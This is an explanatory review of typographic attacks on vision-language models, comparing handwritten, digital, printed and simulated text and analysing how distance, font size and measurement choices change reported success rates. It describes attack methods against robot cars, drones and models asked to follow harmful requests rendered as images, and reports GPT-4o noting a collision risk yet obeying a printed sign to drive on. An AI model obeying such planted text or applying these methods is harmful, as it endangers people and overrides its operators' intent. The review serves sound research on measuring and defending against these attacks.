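# How physical capture conditions affect typographic attacks on vision-language models

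## What a typographic attack is and how its success is measured

A typographic attack is misleading, readable text placed in a scene or image to change the answer of a vision-language model, which is any model that relates images to text. In the standard example, from March 2021, OpenAI researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on a Granny Smith apple and tested it on CLIP, an image-recognition model the company had announced two months earlier. CLIP identified the apple as an iPod. Gizmodo reported that the model was more confident in its answer with the label than without it.

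The apple example was a by-product of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), which studied what single units inside CLIP respond to. Some units respond to one idea in almost any form. One of them fires for a photograph of a spider, the comic-book Spider-Man and the written word "spider". If the written word activates the same unit as the thing, writing the word should be enough to fool the model, and often it was. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Multimodal neurons*, describes a dog that CLIP classified as a piggy bank after the researchers activated a "finance" unit, which also responds to dollar signs. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* mentions another dog that was classified as a pizza. OpenAI named these typographic attacks in its summary and noted that they need "no more technology than pen and paper".

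A word written in pen on a paper label reaches the model only through a photograph, which may be dark, blurred, crooked or taken from across the room. The measured effect of each condition depends heavily on what kind of model a study tests and what it counts as a success.

### How words in a picture sway a model

CLIP is a contrastive model, and so is SigLIP, a later design from the same family. A contrastive model doesn't write anything. It turns the image into a long list of numbers, v, turns each candidate caption into a list of the same length, t, and scores every pair by cosine similarity:

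cos(v, t) = (v · t) / (‖v‖ ‖t‖)

The score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The model's answer is the caption with the highest score. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of objects photographed beside handwritten sticky notes, tested 99 contrastive models this way, scoring each photo against the object's name and the word on the note. In its illustration, a clock next to the word "taxi" gets 87.6% for "taxi" and 12.4% for "clock".

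That formula does not distinguish a picture containing a taxi from one containing the word "taxi". Training moves an image's embedding closer to its caption's. Photographs captioned "taxi" often show the word on the car's roof, which helps explain why the written word shifts an embedding in the same direction as the vehicle does.

A contrastive model's error rate also depends on the list of captions, so it does not measure the model alone. Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, gave CLIP a picture of a cat with the word "dog" on it. With bare captions for a dog and a cat, CLIP could not distinguish the animal from the word. It could when the researchers added captions that also mentioned the writing, such as an animal "with the word 'dog' written on it". The image features therefore already contained the information, but the bare captions could not express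 it.

A generative vision-language model, such as GPT-4o or the open-source LLaVA, takes an image and a question and writes an answer. In LLaVA, a vision encoder turns pixels into numerical features, a projection layer converts the features into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. Misleading words can cause errors in the encoder, as they do in CLIP, or in the language model, which may read the words correctly and then treat them as evidence about the scene or as a request.

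Westerhoff and colleagues have some evidence on how much the encoder and the language model each contribute to the errors. All the LLaVA models they tested use the same OpenAI encoder. The 7-billion-parameter version lost 39 percentage points of accuracy when the misleading word was present, and the 34-billion-parameter version lost 14, so a bigger language model seems to correct for much of what the encoder gets wrong. But when they trained a LLaVA with a more robust encoder, it did no better on the benchmark than the original. I don't think one encoder swap settles the question either way.

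### Labels and instructions

The note on the apple is a label attack because its text names a wrong object or property. *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks* (Qraitem, Tasnim and colleagues, 2024) formally defines an attack as taking an image x with true class y and returning a new image that carries the name of a different class, ŷ. The attack succeeds when the text leads the model to output ŷ. Cheng and colleagues also used text that gave wrong colours, counts and answers to commonsense questions.

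An instruction attack tells the model what to do or say. Here success has no single natural definition, and three recent studies use three:

- Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, count a success whenever the answer contains a target word.
- Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Devil in the Lens*, photographed printed instructions with smart glasses and had another model, GPT-5.2, judge the answers. In their navigation example the wrong direction counts only if the model does not attribute it to the sign.
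- Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, drew harmful requests onto blank images and counted a success when the model complied, with GPT-4o as the judge.

If the target word is "stop" and a model answers that a sign tells it to stop but that it will carry on, the attack counts as a success under the first rule but would not under a rule like the one in the navigation example.

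GPT-4o appears in all of this work, which makes the problem easy to see.

| Study | Attack | What the figure measures | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westerhoff and colleagues | Label, handwritten and photographed | Accuracy drop with two options | 2.7 points |
| Balakrishnan and colleagues | Instruction, digital text | Compliance with a harmful request, at the most effective font size | 7.7% |
| Li and colleagues | Instruction, printed and photographed | Task-specific success at 1 metre | 26.2% |
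| Ling and colleagues | Instruction, printed and photographed | Target word in the answer, navigation task | 95% |

These numbers can all be right, because they come from different pictures, texts and tests. Their ranking therefore doesn't show which capture conditions are dangerous. Trends do carry over from one study to another, such as whether success falls as the camera moves away, and roughly how fast.

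An instruction attack can also fail because the model reads the text perfectly but refuses. Balakrishnan and colleagues tested for refusal by sending the same requests as typed text, where legibility is not an issue, and GPT-4o complied with 35.6% of them. Even perfect reading would therefore not have brought its compliance rate near 100%, so a low rate alone is weak evidence that the text was hard to see.

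### From surface to answer

Between the label and the answer there are nine steps, and different conditions act at each.

1. Someone puts the words on a surface in ink or on a screen, which fixes the font, the colour, the contrast and the shape of the background.
2. Light carries the words towards the camera, so dimness, glare, shadow and anything that stands in the way act here.
3. The lens forms an image of the scene, and its focal length and distance from the text set the size of the letters, while the viewing angle squeezes them and poor focus softens them.
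4. The sensor records that image over a short exposure, with more noise in low light and more blur if the camera or the text moves.
5. Compression shrinks the file by discarding fine detail, and thin pen strokes are fine detail.
6. Resizing fits the picture to the model's input, so the resolution of that input limits how many pixels each letter keeps.
7. Many vision encoders then cut the picture into patches, small squares that they process as units, which makes the size of a letter relative to a patch matter.
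8. The encoder turns the patches into features that mix the words with everything else in view, and here the placement of the text relative to the object can make a difference.
9. The model matches the features to captions or writes an answer, and the wording of the question or the list of options affects what comes out.

Resizing is easy to overlook because it happens after the photograph is taken. If a photograph 4,032 pixels wide is reduced twelvefold for a model that accepts 336, letters 60 pixels tall, which a person can easily read in the original, shrink to 5 pixels. With patches of 14 by 14 pixels, each letter is then about a third of the height of a patch. Westerhoff and colleagues reduced all their photographs to 512 by 512 pixels before giving them to any model, so their results apply to text at that resolution, not at the resolution of the phones that took the pictures.

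They also found that models with smaller patches tended to be easier to fool. Among contrastive models with the same training data, one with 32-pixel patches kept 74.7% accuracy under attack, while most of those with 14-pixel patches kept 62 to 63%. But the largest 14-pixel model kept 70.9%, so patch size can't be the only factor.

Photographed text goes through all nine steps, while digital text, which software draws directly onto an image file, skips the first five. A single change in the scene usually affects more than one step. Dimmer light, for example, lowers the contrast, adds noise and may lead the camera to use a longer exposure, which adds motion blur. An experiment described only as comparing "bright" and "dim" light has changed all of these together.

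### Counting successes

Studies in this field mainly use two measures. The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the model gives the answer the attacker wanted, though the exact definition depends on the study. The accuracy drop is accuracy without the misleading text minus accuracy with it, in percentage points. For example, one mid-sized CLIP-type model tested on the SCAM photographs had an accuracy of 98.71% on clean images and 69.16% under attack, a drop of 29.55 points.

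A loss can be reported in percentage points or as a percentage of the clean score, and the two are easy to confuse. In the experiments of Qraitem and colleagues, the strongest attack lowered the score of GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model, from 72.7% to 31.8%, and that of LLaVA 1.5 from 50.8% to 9.9%. Both lost 40.9 points. The paper reports the losses as 41% and 80% and calls GPT-4V significantly more robust, but the first figure is a drop in points and the second is a share of the clean score. GPT-4V lost 56% of its clean score, which is still better than LLaVA, though by much less than the paper suggests.

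The same experiments show why the clean score is needed, since a small drop in accuracy can come from a weak model as well as a secure one. MiniGPT-4, a small open-source model, lost only 5.3 points to the strongest attack, and the paper ranks it as the most robust of the four. But its clean accuracy was only 27.7%, so it had little to lose, and Qraitem and colleagues suggest that it resisted the attack because it reads text poorly. In the SCAM results, a weak contrastive model even scored higher under attack (74.3%) than on clean images (72.7%).

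Each capture condition needs its own baseline of clean photographs, because bad light or a steep angle hides the object as well as the words. Suppose accuracy on clean photographs falls from 99% in daylight to 85% at dusk, while accuracy under attack falls from 70% to 60%. The drop caused by the attack shrinks from 29 points to 25, so the attack is weaker at dusk even though accuracy under attack is lower. Attack success rates need an equivalent check, which is how often the model gives the attacker's answer when no misleading text is present.

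The last choice is the form of the question. Westerhoff and colleagues gave generative models two options, the object and the attack word, and told them to reply with a letter. This makes scoring simple, but guessing gives 50% accuracy, the question repeats the attack word, and every wrong choice counts as a success for the attack because there is no third option. With an open question ("What is in this picture?"), a model can name something that is neither the object nor the attack word, or describe an apple with a note that reads "iPod", and someone has to decide how to score such answers.

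If a model answering an open question about 100 attacked photographs gets 70 right, gives the attack word in 20 and names an unrelated object in 10, its accuracy is 70% and its attack success rate is 20%. Under a two-option question, the model would have to choose either the correct object or the attack word for those last 10, so both numbers would probably change. Poor photographs widen the difference between the two question formats. When a picture is so blurred that neither the object nor the word is visible, a model with two options can only guess and will choose the attack word about half the time, while a model answering an open question would hardly ever give the attack word by chance.

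That much is arithmetic, but measuring the real gap would require asking both kinds of question about the same photographs. There is evidence that the wording of a question can matter a great deal. Cheng and colleagues cut the average accuracy drop from 42.07 to 13.90 points by giving generative models more informative prompts. However, Westerhoff and colleagues found that a sentence warning the model not to fall for typographic attacks made almost no difference.

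## Photographed attacks compared with digital text

Most research on typographic attacks uses digital text, because software can add a word to thousands of pictures in minutes, whereas a photographed attack requires someone to write a note, place it beside an object and take a picture. When Westerhoff and colleagues built SCAM, their benchmark of objects beside handwritten notes, they listed only three earlier collections of photographed attacks. Much of the literature is therefore a reliable guide to photographed attacks only if digital text and real notes fool models equally often.

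SCAM compares photographed attacks with digital text by replacing the handwriting in photos of notes with digital text. Other studies make the comparison by printing a digital or simulated sign and photographing it in a real scene.

### One photograph, three versions

SCAM contains 1,162 photographs, which nine contributors took with nine smartphones in homes, shops and streets. The photographs cover 660 objects and 206 unrelated English attack words, ranging from everyday nouns to traffic phrases such as "no left turn". Almost no pairing of object and word occurs twice, so the results don't depend on a few unusually strong combinations.

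Each photograph has three versions. The first is the original, with a handwritten word on a note beside the object. For the second, the researchers painted over the writing in the note's colour, leaving the note blank. For the third, they typed the same word onto the blank note in Roboto, a plain sans-serif font, in the colour of the original ink. The blank version is the clean baseline. Because it still includes the note, a drop in accuracy from this baseline can't come from the note hiding part of the object.

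Handwritten text reduced the accuracy of the 99 contrastive models by an average of about 26 percentage points, and digital text reduced it by about 36. Twelve of the models recognised fewer than 90% of the objects even beside a blank note, and these lost almost no accuracy to either kind of writing, which lowered both averages. Without them, the average losses were roughly 30 and 41 points. Of the 87 remaining models, 86 did worse on digital text than on handwriting.

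Unlike the contrastive models, the twelve generative models in the benchmark lose slightly more accuracy on average to handwriting (26.6 points) than to digital text (24.2 points). The table shows a selection of models. In the contrastive models' names, the number after the size letter is the patch width in pixels, and 336 is the input image width.

| Model | Type | Blank note | Handwritten | Digital | Extra loss from digital text |
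|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, RN50 | Contrastive | 97.8% | 36.6% | 22.4% | 14.2 points |
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-B-32 | Contrastive | 96.5% | 60.8% | 33.6% | 27.2 |
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L-14-336 | Contrastive | 99.2% | 33.9% | 26.4% | 7.4 |
| SigLIP, ViT-B-16 | Contrastive | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% | 6.0 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | Generative | 97.5% | 58.4% | 61.5% | −3.0 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | Generative | 99.0% | 84.9% | 85.1% | −0.3 |
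| Gemma 3, 12B | Generative | 99.1% | 52.0% | 64.8% | −12.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Generative | 99.2% | 88.1% | 87.2% | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | Generative | 99.4% | 84.7% | 87.1% | −2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Generative | 99.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o | Generative | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% | 2.2 |

GPT-4o is the most robust model in the benchmark against both handwritten and digital text, but it is one of the four generative models that digital text hurts more than handwriting does. It got about 37 of the 1,162 handwritten images wrong and about 63 of the digital ones. Claude Sonnet 4 made nearly the same number of errors on each, about 103 and 113. By contrast, handwriting lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 12B by nearly 13 points more than digital text did, which amounts to about 150 more errors.

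Digital text in Roboto misleads contrastive models much more than handwriting does. Resolution may be one reason, since thin pen strokes may be lost when images are resized. OpenAI released its ViT-L-14 model in two versions that differ mainly in input size, which allows a rough check. Between the standard version and the 336-pixel version, accuracy on images with digital text hardly changed (26.6% and 26.4%), but accuracy on images with handwriting fell from 40.1% to 33.9%. This drop would be expected if more of the handwriting became readable at the larger input size.

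The gap also shrinks as the input gets larger in OpenAI's older ResNet models, which don't divide images into patches. It falls from 14.2 points in the smallest model to 0.3 in the largest. But this is mostly because digital text becomes less effective, with accuracy rising from 22.4% to 31.8%, and the networks also grow along with their inputs. Resolution is probably only a partial explanation, and only for some models.

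SCAM's design also limits what one can conclude from the gap. The digital word is added to a real photograph, so all three versions have the same object, background, light and phone, and differ only in the writing. The comparison therefore measures the effect of the writing but not of capture conditions, since no scene appears both near and far, or both bright and dim, with everything else held fixed.

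The digital version changes the writing in two ways at once, because it replaces the handwriting with Roboto and the new text never passes through a camera. A fourth version, with the word printed in Roboto, stuck on the note and photographed, would separate the effect of the pen from the effect of the camera, but SCAM doesn't include one.

### Do the same pictures fool the models?

The two versions can have the same average even when different images fool the model, so Westerhoff and colleagues counted how many images fooled each model in both versions, in neither, or in only one. These are the average counts per model, excluding the weak contrastive models.

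| Images that fool the model | Contrastive models | Generative models |
|---|---|---|
| In neither version | 648 | 741 |
| Only with digital text | 154 | 96 |
| Only with handwriting | 18 | 124 |
| In both versions | 341 | 201 |

Digital attacks fool contrastive models more often than handwritten ones do, although the paper concludes from these figures that synthetic attacks are "just as effective as real-world ones" and can stand in for them in research. Digital text fools the average contrastive model on 495 images and handwriting on 359, so a study that used only digital text would overstate the success of handwritten notes by more than a third. When only one version works, it is the digital one almost nine times out of ten.

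Digital text is a decent worst-case test for a contrastive model, though this is visible only in the image-by-image results, not in the averages. Of the 359 images on which handwriting succeeds, 341 also fool the model with digital text. Handwriting succeeds on only 18 of the 666 images where digital text fails, or under 3%. If the model resists the Roboto word on a given picture, it will very probably resist the sticky note as well.

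Generative models show the opposite pattern. The totals are close, with attacks succeeding on 297 images in digital text and 325 in handwriting, but the outcomes differ on 220 images, about 19% of the set, compared with 172 for the contrastive models. Handwriting succeeds on 124 of the 865 images where digital text fails, or about 14%. A developer who tested a generative model only with digital text would miss more than a third of the images that fool it in handwriting.

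Some of that disagreement may be noise. A contrastive model gives the same score every time it processes the same picture, but a generative model's answers can vary between runs. The researchers also shuffled the order of the two options to cancel out any preference for the letter "a". If they reshuffled the options for each version of a picture, the new order alone could change some answers. Running the handwritten set twice and counting how often a model's answers change would show how much of the 19% comes from the writing, but the paper doesn't report such a figure.

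Both versions fool a generative model on 201 images, compared with roughly 83 if they succeeded independently at these rates. The 83 is a crude estimate because the table averages over very different models. Some images are therefore vulnerable in either form, presumably because the object is hard to recognise or the word suits the scene.

The 4-billion and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 have the same accuracy on digital text, 64.80%, although they differ by six points on handwriting. The match could be a coincidence or a mistake. If it is a mistake, the largest gap in favour of handwriting is unreliable, but the average gap over the other eleven models is still about 1.5 points in the same direction.

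Model rankings on digital text also don't fully match those on handwriting. SigLIP models score far above OpenAI's original CLIP models in both versions, but closer comparisons can reverse. OpenAI's ViT-B-16 beats the company's largest ResNet by 39.7% to 32.0% on handwriting but loses by 20.2% to 31.8% on digital text. Someone choosing between the two for a camera-based product would therefore pick a different model depending on which version of the benchmark they ran.

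### The older photographed sets

Before SCAM, researchers had few datasets of photographed attacks. A 2022 set by Materzyńska and colleagues has 180 images, covering 20 objects but only 8 attack words. PAINT, published the same year by Ilharco and colleagues, has 110 images, covering 89 objects and 87 words. RTA-100, by Azuma and Matsui (2023), is nearly as large as SCAM, with 1,000 images covering 100 objects and 100 words. None of the three includes a systematic set of digital copies of its own scenes, so researchers can't use them to compare photographed and digital attacks on the same scenes, as they can with SCAM's three versions.

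PAINT has only 110 images, so a measured accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, compared with about 3 points for SCAM. Two models can differ by 8 points on PAINT by chance alone. OpenAI's ViT-B-32 keeps 60.8% accuracy on SCAM's handwritten notes, 52.7% on PAINT and 51.4% on RTA-100. The difference between SCAM and RTA-100 is too large to be due to chance, so the photographs or words in RTA-100 must be harder in some way. The PAINT score alone would be weaker evidence because the dataset is so small.

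In PAINT, a study on repairing models, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP-type model on a task it was bad at, then averaged the new weights with the old ones so that it kept its other abilities. For typographic attacks, they fine-tuned the model on digital text, and the repaired model also made fewer mistakes on their photographs. So a defence learned from digital text can work against text on paper. This does not show that the two kinds of text are equally dangerous, because the same repair could work against both even if one were much more dangerous.

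### Printing the sign and photographing it again

*SceneTAP* (Cao, Xing and colleagues, 2024) began with typographic attacks on digital images. For each image, GPT-4o chose a plausible wrong answer and a surface where text might naturally appear, and an image generator then drew the word into the scene. The researchers tested these images on GPT-4o itself and three open-source models, and compared them with simpler attacks that put the text in the centre or the margin.

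Averaged over all tasks, the attack success rate on GPT-4o rose from 15.8% with no attack to 33.8% with one. For the open-source models, it rose from 26.0% to 56.6%. The rates without an attack are high because models' answers to open-ended questions were often counted as successful attacks even when no attack was present. On questions about driving scenes, GPT-4o's rate was 47.1% without an attack and 73.4% with one, so the attack accounts for only about 26 percentage points of the 73.4%.

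For the physical test, the researchers printed the words they had generated, stuck them up in the original scenes and took new photographs. This is a nearly ideal comparison because the same word appears in the same place both digitally and on paper. But they did this for only four scenes, showing four models' answers to each as illustrations, so there is no physical success rate to compare with the digital ones. The test shows that a printed word can still work as an attack when photographed, but four successes are too few to estimate how often, since an attack that works half the time has a one-in-sixteen chance of succeeding in all four scenes.

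*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) includes a larger physical test. It studies instruction attacks on robotic systems in which a vision-language model makes decisions for a drone or a car. The attack software searched for signs that worked across a whole group of images, adjusting the text and usually the colours. The targets were GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, a much smaller open model.

Before printing any signs, they ran three digital tests. In two of them, which used simulator images, a drone had to choose a safe roof for an emergency landing or find a particular police car. In the third, a driving model had to say what the car should do, based on real photographs of city streets with the sign added by software. The results below are for images that were not used to design the signs.

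| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Finding a police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |

The physical test used a small robotic car with a camera on the front. The researchers parked a second robot in its path, so the correct decision was to stop. They tried to make the model drive on by placing a printed sign either on the second robot or beside it, and they varied the lighting and positions between photographs. Without a sign, GPT-4o chose to drive on 4.3% of the time. This rose to 87.8% with the sign on the second robot and 92.5% with the sign beside it. InternVL's rate rose from 17.4% without a sign to 54.3% with the sign on the robot and 42.1% with the sign beside it.

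The attack still worked when the text was printed. In one example, GPT-4o read the sign correctly, noted that the car might collide with something, and told the car to go ahead anyway.

The printed signs had higher success rates (88% and 93%) than the digital ones (82%), but the tests differ too much to show that printed signs work better. The digital driving test used street scenes from a driving dataset, while the robot drove in a hallway. The digital test also pools several target decisions, including stopping and turning, while the robot test has only one. In addition, the researchers designed new signs for the robot, using photographs of its surroundings.

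Burbano and colleagues report one closer digital comparison, which counts only the driving attacks meant to keep the car moving. These succeeded 84.2% of the time against GPT-4o and 55.2% against InternVL. The printed signs seem to have done about as well against GPT-4o and the same or somewhat worse against InternVL. Three of the four printed results have plus-or-minus ranges of 12 to 18 points, so only a large difference would have shown up. A better comparison would be the success rate of the robot signs when the software pasted them into the hallway photographs. The design process must have produced this figure, but the table of physical results omits it.

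Another experiment in the same paper shows how a digital test can overstate an attack's success. The researchers designed some drone-landing signs for a single image each, as SceneTAP does, and others for a group of images. The single-image signs misled GPT-4o 84.4% of the time on the images they were designed for, but only 48.4% of the time on new images. The success rate of the group signs was 72.8% on their original images and 71.4% on new ones.

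This matters for photographed attacks because a photograph never exactly matches the image the designer worked from. The viewpoint shifts slightly, the light changes, or someone walks past. A success rate measured on the image for which the text was designed, as SceneTAP's digital rates were, is therefore likely to be too high for a printed copy. SCAM does not have this problem because its contributors wrote their words without tuning them to any model.

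However, a moving viewpoint does not necessarily weaken an attack designed for varied conditions. In a simulated flight with constantly changing altitude, angle and light, one landing sign diverted the drone in 92% of runs. With no sign, the drone chose the safe roof every time. The 92% rate is higher than the 73% for still images, but it comes from repeated runs of one flight path with a single sign, so it is weak evidence about other signs or roofs.

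### From a simulator to a vehicle

Ling and colleagues' January 2026 study is the broadest comparison between simulated and printed signs. Simulation falls between digital text and photography. The sign is an object in a three-dimensional scene, so it looks smaller from a distance and narrower from the side, as a real one would. But the simulator has no physical lens or sensor, and the lighting is only as realistic as the software.

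The researchers used two simulators. Embodied City reproduces real urban streets with traffic and pedestrians, and Habitat provides indoor spaces. In each, they tested ten models on scene questions, task planning and navigation, using more than 100 different user requests. The models came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. All of them date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are for models that newer ones have since replaced.

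The physical test used a camera mounted on an unmanned ground vehicle. The vehicle sent its pictures to a server, where the model chose one of six commands, such as to turn left or stop, and the server steered the vehicle accordingly. The trials took place in an office, on one floor of a building and on an outdoor road. As in the simulators, any answer containing the target word counted as a success. The test covered six of the ten models, all on the navigation task.

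| Model | Simulated city | Simulated interior | Real vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 90% | 95% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98% | 93% | 92% |
| Gemini 1 Pro (002) | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Gemini 1 Flash | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98% | 86% | 98% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 73% | 71% | 80% |

Attack success rates range from 71% to 98% in simulation and from 80% to 98% in the real-world tests. Across the six models, attacks succeeded on average 94% of the time in the simulated city, 89% in the simulated interiors and just under 94% on the vehicle. The gap between the two simulators is larger than the gap between the simulated city and reality, and on some tasks the simulators differ far more. For GPT-4o mini, which was not tested on the vehicle, question-answering attacks succeeded 20% of the time in the city and 76% indoors. Success rates therefore depend on the simulator, and a close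 match to reality in one may be partly luck.

Those figures are encouraging for anyone who wants to study physical attacks without a robot, but the simulated and real results may match less closely than they appear to. Five of the six models score 98% in the simulated city, which leaves almost no room for the real rate to be higher. The researchers also screened candidate texts before printing a sign and kept those that a model could read most reliably, so both the simulated and real tests used unusually legible text. The rate for a scribbled note might drop much more between the simulator and a real street.

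The choice of models also narrows the range. The six models in the vehicle trials did not include Claude 3.5 Haiku, which resisted most of the navigation attacks in both simulators (29% and 31% success), or the smaller Llama 3.2, for which 44% of attacks succeeded in the city and 79% indoors. Across all ten models, success rates for simulated navigation attacks ranged from 29% to 98%. Because no resistant model took part, the vehicle trials can't show whether a model that resists a simulated sign also resists a printed one.

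The loose success criterion affects the simulated and real rates alike, so it distorts the comparison less than the rates themselves. The missing baseline is a bigger problem, because the results list no trials without a sign, and a cautious navigation model will sometimes output "stop" without one. If it does so more often in a real corridor than in a simulated one, that raises the real success rate even if the sign has no effect.

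The results for Llama 3.2 90B are also inconsistent. Its overall rate on the vehicle is 80%, but in the tests that varied one condition at a time it mostly scored between 60% and 67%, even at the most favourable setting. Only the trials with the sign one metre away, at 81%, come close to the overall rate. The other five models show no discrepancy of that size. Perhaps the overall trials took place at very short range, or Llama's answers varied a lot between sessions. Either way, the difference of 13 to 20 points between these two sets of real trials is larger than the difference between Llama's real and simulated rates.

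## Text size and distance

When a sign moves away from the camera, its letters get smaller in the image, and below a certain height a model can't read them. Poor focus, haze and camera shake can also soften a distant sign, but only the loss of size can be calculated exactly from geometry.

The simplest description of a camera is a pinhole. Light from the top and bottom of a letter passes through a single point and lands on the sensor, which makes two triangles of the same shape, one in front of the pinhole and one behind it. If the letter has a real height H and stands at a distance D, its height h in the image is

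h = f × H / D

where f is the focal length. With f in pixels, h is in pixels too. The focal length in pixels depends on the width of the image, W, and the horizontal field of view, θ:

f = (W / 2) / tan(θ / 2)

For a frame 1,920 pixels wide with a 90° field of view, the focal length f is 960 pixels. A letter 5 cm tall is 960 × 0.05 / 2 = 24 pixels high at 2 metres and 9.6 pixels high at 5 metres. If software shrinks the frame to 512 pixels wide before the model sees it, those heights fall to about 6.4 and 2.6 pixels.

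The text's width and height shrink in the same proportion, so its area falls with the square of the distance. At 5 metres, the letters in the example are 40% as tall as at 2 metres but have only 16% of the area. Studies that report text size as a share of the image area can therefore make a change in letter height look bigger than it is. When a sign shrinks from 12% of the image to 3%, its letters are still half as tall as before.

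A letter's height in pixels depends on the camera as well as the distance. Narrowing the field of view from 90° to 60° raises the focal length of the same 1,920-pixel frame to about 1,660 pixels, so the letter at 5 metres is nearly 17 pixels high instead of 9.6.

Font sizes also need converting, because they include the space above and below the letters. In a typical sans-serif font, a capital is about 70% as tall as the font size and a lowercase letter such as "x" is about half as tall, so 10-pixel text has capitals roughly 7 pixels tall.

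### Changing only the size

Software can change the height of digital text without changing the rest of the image. In 2024, Cheng and colleagues wrote a wrong answer onto each of 1,570 images (500 for naming an object, 190 for colours, 380 for counting and 500 for commonsense questions) and varied the text's size, opacity, colour and position one at a time. They tested font sizes of 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 pixels on two open models, LLaVA 1.5 and InstructBLIP. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost compared with clean images.

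| Model and task | 3 px | 6 px | 9 px | 12 px | 15 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5, objects | 16.6 | 36.8 | 50.2 | 55.2 | 57.8 |
| LLaVA 1.5, colours | 3.6 | 3.6 | 22.0 | 26.2 | 25.6 |
| LLaVA 1.5, counting | 0.7 | 2.0 | 25.2 | 36.0 | 39.1 |
| LLaVA 1.5, reasoning | 0.6 | 5.0 | 31.6 | 36.4 | 39.8 |
| InstructBLIP, objects | 0.2 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 25.0 | 35.6 |
| InstructBLIP, colours | 0.4 | 0.9 | −1.2 | 10.4 | 28.2 |
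| InstructBLIP, counting | 0.8 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 19.7 | 29.5 |
| InstructBLIP, reasoning | −1.4 | −1.0 | 1.4 | 18.7 | 29.2 |

The losses jump between certain font sizes rather than growing steadily. On three of the four tasks, 6-pixel text hardly affects LLaVA, but the model loses another 18 to 27 points when the font grows to 9 pixels. InstructBLIP shows the same pattern one step later, between 9 and 12 pixels.

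Input resolution may explain the delay. The paper lists LLaVA with a 336-pixel CLIP encoder and InstructBLIP with the plain version, which normally takes 224-pixel images. If both models resize the same picture to fit, text must be 1.5 times as tall in the original to reach InstructBLIP's encoder at the same pixel height as it reaches LLaVA's, which is about the shift in the table. This is only a plausible explanation, because the two models also have different language models and ways of passing on image features.

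Text size does affect how the models compare, though. Cheng and colleagues used 15-pixel text for their main tests and found InstructBLIP more robust, with an overall loss of 27.1 points against 42.3 for LLaVA. But LLaVA's losses had almost levelled off by 15 pixels, while InstructBLIP's were still rising by 10 to 18 points with each increase in size. InstructBLIP probably seemed more robust partly because the text was still too small to affect it fully, and a test with 20- or 25-pixel text might have narrowed the gap.

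Oddly, 3-pixel text lowered LLaVA's accuracy by 16.6 points on the object task but had almost no effect on the other tasks. The images for each task came from different datasets, and the paper doesn't give their dimensions, so 3 pixels may have been a larger share of the image in one dataset than in another. The paper's text also gives an 11% drop in accuracy for 6-pixel writing, which matches neither model's result on the object task.

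In April 2026, Balakrishnan and colleagues published a finer sweep of font sizes on newer models. They took 1,000 harmful requests from a public safety benchmark and rendered each in black sans-serif type on a white image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, at twelve font sizes from 6 to 28 pixels. The model received each image with a neutral instruction to follow the text in it, with the providers' extra content filters off. These are the success rates at six of the twelve sizes and for the same requests as typed text.

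| Font size | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen3-VL 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 px | 0.3% | 1.2% | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| 8 px | 3.5% | 10.5% | 67.9% | 40.8% |
| 10 px | 6.4% | 21.6% | 73.5% | 43.1% |
| 12 px | 7.0% | 18.8% | 75.5% | 42.7% |
| 20 px | 7.7% | 16.4% | 73.8% | 48.2% |
| 28 px | 5.7% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 46.0% |
| Typed text | 35.6% | 46.6% | 85.0% | 48.9% |

Attack success is low at a font size of 6 pixels, rises until 10 or 12, and then stays roughly flat. The success rates count compliance with harmful requests, so they depend on whether the model refuses as well as whether it can read the text. The rate at which success levels off mostly reflects how willing the model is to comply, while the font size at which success rises depends more on how well the model reads.

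Mistral's curve shows most clearly how font size affects reading, because the model refuses so little. Its rate rises from 15% to 68% when the font grows by two pixels. At 8 pixels, Mistral reaches 90% of its peak and Qwen 85%, while GPT-4o and Claude reach about half of theirs. So either the reading threshold varies between models by a pixel or two, or the services that host them first shrink the image by different amounts.

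The paper says that mid-range font sizes are the most effective, but the differences along the plateau are probably noise. The researchers reran the 20-pixel images unchanged for a separate test of image quality, and the rate went from 7.7% to 6.0% for GPT-4o, from 16.4% to 18.0% for Claude, and from 48.2% to 43.4% for Qwen. Since repeating a condition can move a rate by nearly 5 points, Claude's small peak at 10 pixels isn't good evidence that text of that size is more dangerous than larger text.

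Research on reading without an attack also finds a threshold. *Exploring Perceptual Limitation of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) tested models on numbers of 3, 5 and 7 digits in the centre of an image. It kept the numbers the same size in the image and changed only how finely they were drawn. Accuracy improved up to a certain level of detail and then stayed stable. That level was the same for every model tested and for all three lengths, and it was close to the point at which people start to struggle.

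Distance makes a letter smaller in the frame and also reduces its detail, because fewer pixels on the sensor record it. These two effects can be separated by enlarging the photograph afterwards, which increases the letter's size without restoring the detail.

### Notes, simulated signs and real distances

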